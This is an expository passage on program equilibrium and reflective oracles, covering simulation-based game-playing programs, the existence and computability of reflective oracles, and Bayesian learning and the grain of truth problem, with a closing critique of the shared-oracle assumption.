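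Without further changes, these programs halt almost surely but have an infinite expected running time when ε is small. With n players, a program with count T leads to (n + 1)ᵀ runs, including its own. For three players and a count of 10, that is more than a million. Nearly all of these runs are duplicates, because each time step has only n distinct runs. If the programs store and reuse results, a count of 10 requires only 30 simulations, and the expected running time becomes finite.

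How much these programs can achieve depends on whether the players share a source of randomness. If all the programs read the same random sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem: the programs can sustain any achievable average payoffs, including those that require coordinated random actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Each program also has private random numbers, and the other players may want to punish it for using them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell whether a program's output depends on these numbers, so the programs check only whether it reads them, which they can easily observe while simulating it. Replacing "never halts" with "hasn't halted after ten seconds" likewise swaps an undecidable question for one a program can check.

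Without shared randomness, some equilibria disappear. In another of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. The first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout the simulations. When the simulated pirate defects, the real one may not, because its random numbers are independent. The other two therefore can't match their punishment to the actual defection or coordinate it with each other. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the first pirate gets at least 10.65 on average, whichever punishment the others choose, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium for these programs.

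They prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs in general can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's comparison of texts can. Their proof has to exclude programs that deliberately fail to halt. Exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can achieve without shared randomness remains open. This limit doesn't apply to games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, where the opponent's cooperation adds 2 and one's own defection adds 1. In these games, even without shared randomness, the programs can sustain any outcome that independent choices can produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to.

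## Reflective oracles and consistent mutual prediction

Two programs that simulate each other will run forever, however fast their computers are, unless they have a timer or a small chance of acting without simulating the other. This raises the question of whether perfect mutual prediction is consistent, regardless of how much computation it would take.

A program with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another program that uses the same oracle, since that program may do the opposite of what is predicted. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that avoids this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and it randomises its answer when a fixed one would lead to a contradiction.

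### What the oracle has to answer

A query consists of a program M and a probability p. M may toss coins and query the oracle, and if it halts, it outputs 1 or 0. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".

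In every other case the oracle may answer either way, or at random. The conditions use M's probabilities when it runs with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers must be right about programs whose behaviour depends on them.

If M halts with probability one, the oracle is free to give either answer only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. Suppose instead that M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for p below 0.3 and "no" for p above 0.5, and is free in between. If M never halts, neither condition applies, so the oracle may give either answer for every p.

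*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lets the oracle answer separately for each p in the free range. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition that requires a single threshold for each program, with "yes" for every p below it and "no" for every p above it. The threshold then serves as the probability that M outputs 1. In the example it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, so the oracle in effect divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs. A referee who enters an action for a program that takes too long does something similar, but only after waiting.

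A program can locate M's threshold to any desired precision. It starts with p = ½, moves on to ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries narrow the threshold to an interval of about 0.001. The program never runs M, so this works even if M runs forever.

The oracle's random answers are independent, even when two programs submit the same query. Otherwise, a mismatcher in matching pennies could repeat the matcher's query, learn which side the matcher would show, and show the other.

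### A contrary program with access to the oracle

Let R be a program that asks the oracle whether R itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. R outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability a, R outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- Suppose a is less than ½. Then R outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle has to answer "yes" every time. That makes a equal to 1, a contradiction.
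- Suppose a is greater than ½. Then R outputs 0 with probability greater than ½, so the oracle has to answer "no" every time. That makes a equal to 0, a contradiction.
- Suppose a is exactly ½. Then R outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, neither condition applies, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. If R asks about 0.8 instead of ½, then by the same argument the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.2, and R outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

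A logical inductor handles a sentence about its own price similarly, by setting a price close to the threshold, but that sentence is still either true or false. R's output is random, so no one can predict it on a particular run, although the oracle's answers about its probabilities are correct.

A reflective oracle is not a halting tester. If it answers "yes" for M and ½, M may output 1 or run forever. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can decide halting by consulting a reflective oracle if the program must work with every such oracle.

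### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof of Fallenstein and colleagues uses two tables. One gives the probability of "yes" for each query. The other gives each program a value between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the program outputs 1. The tables have to fit together:

- The answer to a query about M and p is "yes" if M's value is above p, "no" if it is below p, and anything if the two are equal.
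- A program that halts with output 1 has the value 1, and one that halts with output 0 has the value 0. Otherwise, M's value equals the value of the program one step of computation later. If that step is a coin toss or a query, M's value is the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Applying these rules to any pair of tables gives a set of permitted new pairs, because the rules leave some entries free. This set is never empty, it contains every average of two of its members, and it meets a continuity condition. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair belongs to its own set of permitted new pairs. That pair obeys all the rules at once, so it describes a reflective oracle.

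When a program loops forever, the rules require only that its value stay the same from one step to the next. Any number between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, so the oracle can assign the program any value in that range.

This proof gives no method for finding an oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that computes one in the limit. The algorithm lists all queries and, at stage k, considers candidate oracles that answer only the first k, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A candidate passes if running each program for k steps reveals no violation of either condition. When a candidate passes, the algorithm tries to extend it to stage k + 1, and it backtracks if no extension passes. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, and because a reflective oracle exists, some path through the stages never fails. The choice at each stage therefore eventually stops changing,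 which makes the resulting oracle limit-computable, but the algorithm does not indicate when a choice is final.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(1) and u(0) be its payoffs from them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program E that works out both payoffs, running the other players' programs where necessary, and outputs 1 with probability

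(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

On average this is above ½ if action 1 has the higher expected payoff and below ½ if action 0 does. The agent queries the oracle about E and ½ and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". If the expected payoffs are equal, either answer is fine. The other players' programs do the same, and each halts after one query, so there is no endless chain of simulations.

In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the matcher shows heads and y the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher's expected payoff is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so the matcher's program E outputs "heads" with probability y. The mismatcher's program outputs "heads" with probability 1 − x. If y were above ½, the matcher would always show heads and the mismatcher would then always show tails, making y equal to 0, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if y is below ½,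 so y is ½, and by the same reasoning x is too. The randomness in both players' choices comes entirely from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its conditions for the players' queries. Classical game theory treats players as a special kind of object and allows them to randomise. In this model, a player is an ordinary program, its environment is also a program, and equilibrium play follows from each player choosing the better action.

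Even with perfect prediction, the agent does not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting yields one unit more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, or ⅓ after scaling. E therefore outputs "defect" with probability ⅔, the oracle answers "yes", and the agent always defects, even against its own copy. The agent uses causal decision theory, so it holds the opponent's action fixed while comparing its own options. FairBot(k) gets a higher payoff against its copy because its rule makes its action depend on the opponent's.

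The oracle can still end the deadlock between two CopyBots. Suppose each one, instead of running the other, queries the oracle on whether the other cooperates with probability greater than ½, then cooperates if the answer is "yes" and defects if "no". Both programs now halt, but three outcomes are consistent, and a reflective oracle exists for each: both always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperates with probability ½. This CopyBot is also easy to exploit, because an opponent that cooperates 51% of the time makes it cooperate every time and earns an average payoff of 2.49.

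### Players who have to learn

The players discussed so far know each other's programs. In a repeated game, a player that doesn't know its opponent's program can try to learn the opponent's strategy from its moves. A Bayesian player starts with probabilities for the strategies its opponent might follow, updates them after every round, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider two such players in an infinitely repeated game with discounting, where each knows only its own payoffs. They prove that if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually follows, both will eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They call this condition on beliefs a grain of truth. According to Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment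 on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, a grain of truth does not ensure even approximate equilibrium play when the game is long but finite.

A probability of one in a billion is enough, but the condition has to hold for all the players at once. Each player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs, so each player's beliefs must give some probability to the best replies that the others choose. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class.

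Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the strategy gₜ cooperates until round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who believes that its opponent follows one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect for good, which is also one of the strategies gₜ.

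Adding tit for tat to the class is enough to break this, as Leike and colleagues point out. For example, a player that defected early, to defect before its opponent did, may later want to cooperate once to find out whether the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the class does that.

The class of all computable strategies fails too. In repeated matching pennies, suppose a program B plays a best reply to beliefs that give every computable strategy positive probability. A contrary program can run B on the moves so far and play the move that beats B's next one. The contrary program is computable, so B should learn to predict it and start winning, but B loses every round. So no such B exists, and if two players each best reply to beliefs of this kind, both are wrong to believe the other is computable. The class of all strategies doesn't work either, because there are too many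 to give each one a positive probability.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues use the class of strategies that programs can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, as well as the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the class other agents use.

1. **Every program counts as a strategy.** No algorithm can list exactly those programs that always output an action. With the oracle, no one has to, because the oracle's thresholds supply action probabilities for programs that would run forever.
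2. **Beliefs about the class are computable with the oracle.** A player can spread its initial probabilities over the whole list of programs, for instance by giving shorter ones more. A program with the oracle can then work out how likely the opponent's next move is.
3. **So are best replies.** The player compares its actions with queries like the one about E. It never has to establish that two actions are exactly equal in value, which might take forever, because either answer is acceptable in that case.

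The contrary program that defeated B is also in the class, but it is no longer guaranteed to win. It can find out the probability that B shows heads, but when B is indifferent between the two sides, B's choice comes from a random answer that the contrary program does not receive.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not entirely correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on players who don't know the game. They supply the missing proof and extend the oracle to more than two actions. The results now cover the three situations in the table, where a strategy is within ε of a best reply if the player could gain at most ε by switching.

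| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best reply | A Nash equilibrium from the start |
| The game, which repeats forever | Best reply to beliefs about the whole class | From some round on, play is close to that of an equilibrium in which all strategies are within ε of a best reply |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | The probability that each strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to one |

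In the known repeated game, the result holds with probability one for every ε above zero. If the players of matching pennies care mostly about the current round, they end up showing each side about half the time. A Bayesian player always has a best reply that doesn't randomise, but that reply is typically impossible to compute even with the oracle. The players randomise because the oracle does so when their options are tied.

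Bayesian players can fail if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where the matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, but either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Neither does, because each began with a strong belief that departing from its own pattern would bring a payoff of 0 forever, and so never tests that belief. This happens even though both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

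Thompson sampling makes players run such tests. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis over a period that covers most of the discounted future before picking again. Players using this method converge in any computable game, including one that never repeats, and they needn't know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is.

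This result is limited in two ways. The players learn only about situations they encounter, so their strategies may be poor for situations that never arise. Also, "best reply" here means best from the current point on, so a player whose experiments have led to a permanent payoff of 0 still counts as playing a best reply, because nothing it could do now would raise its payoff.

### An agent that predicts itself

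The same class of strategies also works for an agent that is unsure of its own future behaviour. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, considers all computable environments and plans the best sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which strategy it is following. For each action it could take now, it predicts its later actions as it would predict another agent's, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

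Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but their argument assumed that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers. They gave no class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the class based on a reflective oracle. They don't complete the convergence proof, which needs a further technical condition that nobody has established for any class.

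Self-AIXI assigns probabilities to its later actions but compares its present options without using any probability of choosing them. This is compatible with Levi and Spohn's view that such probabilities are useless to an agent while it is deliberating.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related device, the reflective universal inductor, and proves that one exists for every prior in a broad class. The aim is to describe universes that contain Bayesian agents who use the inductor to predict their own universe.

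### Rational players who cannot predict each other

These results appear to conflict with an earlier theorem. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that when players are uncertain about their opponents' payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. A player has to act while it is still learning, and the opponent sees the action and may change its behaviour in response, which invalidates the prediction. They show that this feedback keeps the predicted probabilities substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time.

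Matching pennies shows how the argument works. Suppose each payoff is changed before the game starts by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and the probability of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomises. If the players could predict each other's moves, both would expect to win the same round, although only one can win. They must therefore be either bad at predicting or not rational.

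Wyeth and colleagues explain that their theorem is unaffected because Foster and Young's assumption never holds in this setting. The players in the theorem consider only games and strategies that programs can compute with the oracle. There are infinitely many of these, but one can list them and give each a positive probability. A payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certain not to be on any such list.

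Exact ties in expected value also become possible. A player's beliefs include programs that never halt, and the oracle's definition leaves open what those programs count as doing. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this freedom gives the oracle enough influence over the expected values to make them exactly equal. This freedom therefore allows rational players to randomise.

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what players might face. Real payoffs have limited precision, so a list of possibilities is more realistic than a continuum. But the positive theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes, so players who have a few thousand rounds can take little reassurance from it.

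Randomness also explains why a theorem by John Nachbar doesn't apply to the class. Roughly, Nachbar showed that players can't both learn to predict each other and have nearly best replies available if their class of strategies meets certain conditions. One condition is that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions that the randomising one plays with more than some minimum probability. The oracle's class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program number t does and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number t, and in round t it takes an action that this contrary strategy never takes.

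### What a shared oracle assumes

No computer can implement a reflective oracle. A program can compute the limit-computable version only through a series of guesses that eventually converge, and an agent with a deadline can't tell how good the current guess is. The limiting prices of a logical inductor have the same drawback.

The objection is weaker for a finite set of programs that always halt, ask only about each other, and make a limited number of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n queries about such programs into an ordinary game in which any Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. If no program makes more than B queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players. For example, when n = 2 and B = 2, it has ten players. For each query, one player determines the answer. The other players supply independent copies of the random answers, and a variant of matching pennies keeps the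 copies accurate. An algorithm for finding equilibria can therefore replace the oracle, although it may need far more time than the programs do.

A deeper difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. In the coordination game, where players get 1 each for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, one oracle makes both choose left, another makes both choose right, and a third makes each toss a coin, for an average of only ½ each. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of an ordinary finite game with rational payoffs and two actions per player has an oracle that produces it, so picking an oracle means picking an equilibrium. If one player uses the oracle for "left" and the other uses the oracle for "right", both get 0, even though each plays the best reply to what its own oracle predicts.

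Oracles can differ even more in their answers about programs that never halt. For example, a list of programs could all loop forever and differ only in a number written in a comment. An oracle could answer "yes" about the nth of them exactly if the nth program on a list of all ordinary programs halts. This oracle would still meet both conditions, so it would be reflective, and it would also solve the halting problem. It could not be limit-computable, by the argument Leike and colleagues use to separate reflective oracles from halting testers.

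A critic could therefore say that introducing the oracle assumes what it was meant to explain. Economists have long asked why players with private strategies should expect each other to play one particular equilibrium, and a common oracle resolves this by giving them all the same predictions in advance. The criticism is strongest for one-shot games. Players who learn can start with quite different beliefs and still converge, but they too need the same oracle, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. For example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the strategies gₜ, two Bayesian players may eventually cooperate forever or defect forever, depending on their initial beliefs.

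Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They find the assumption more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that the assumption might also be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.
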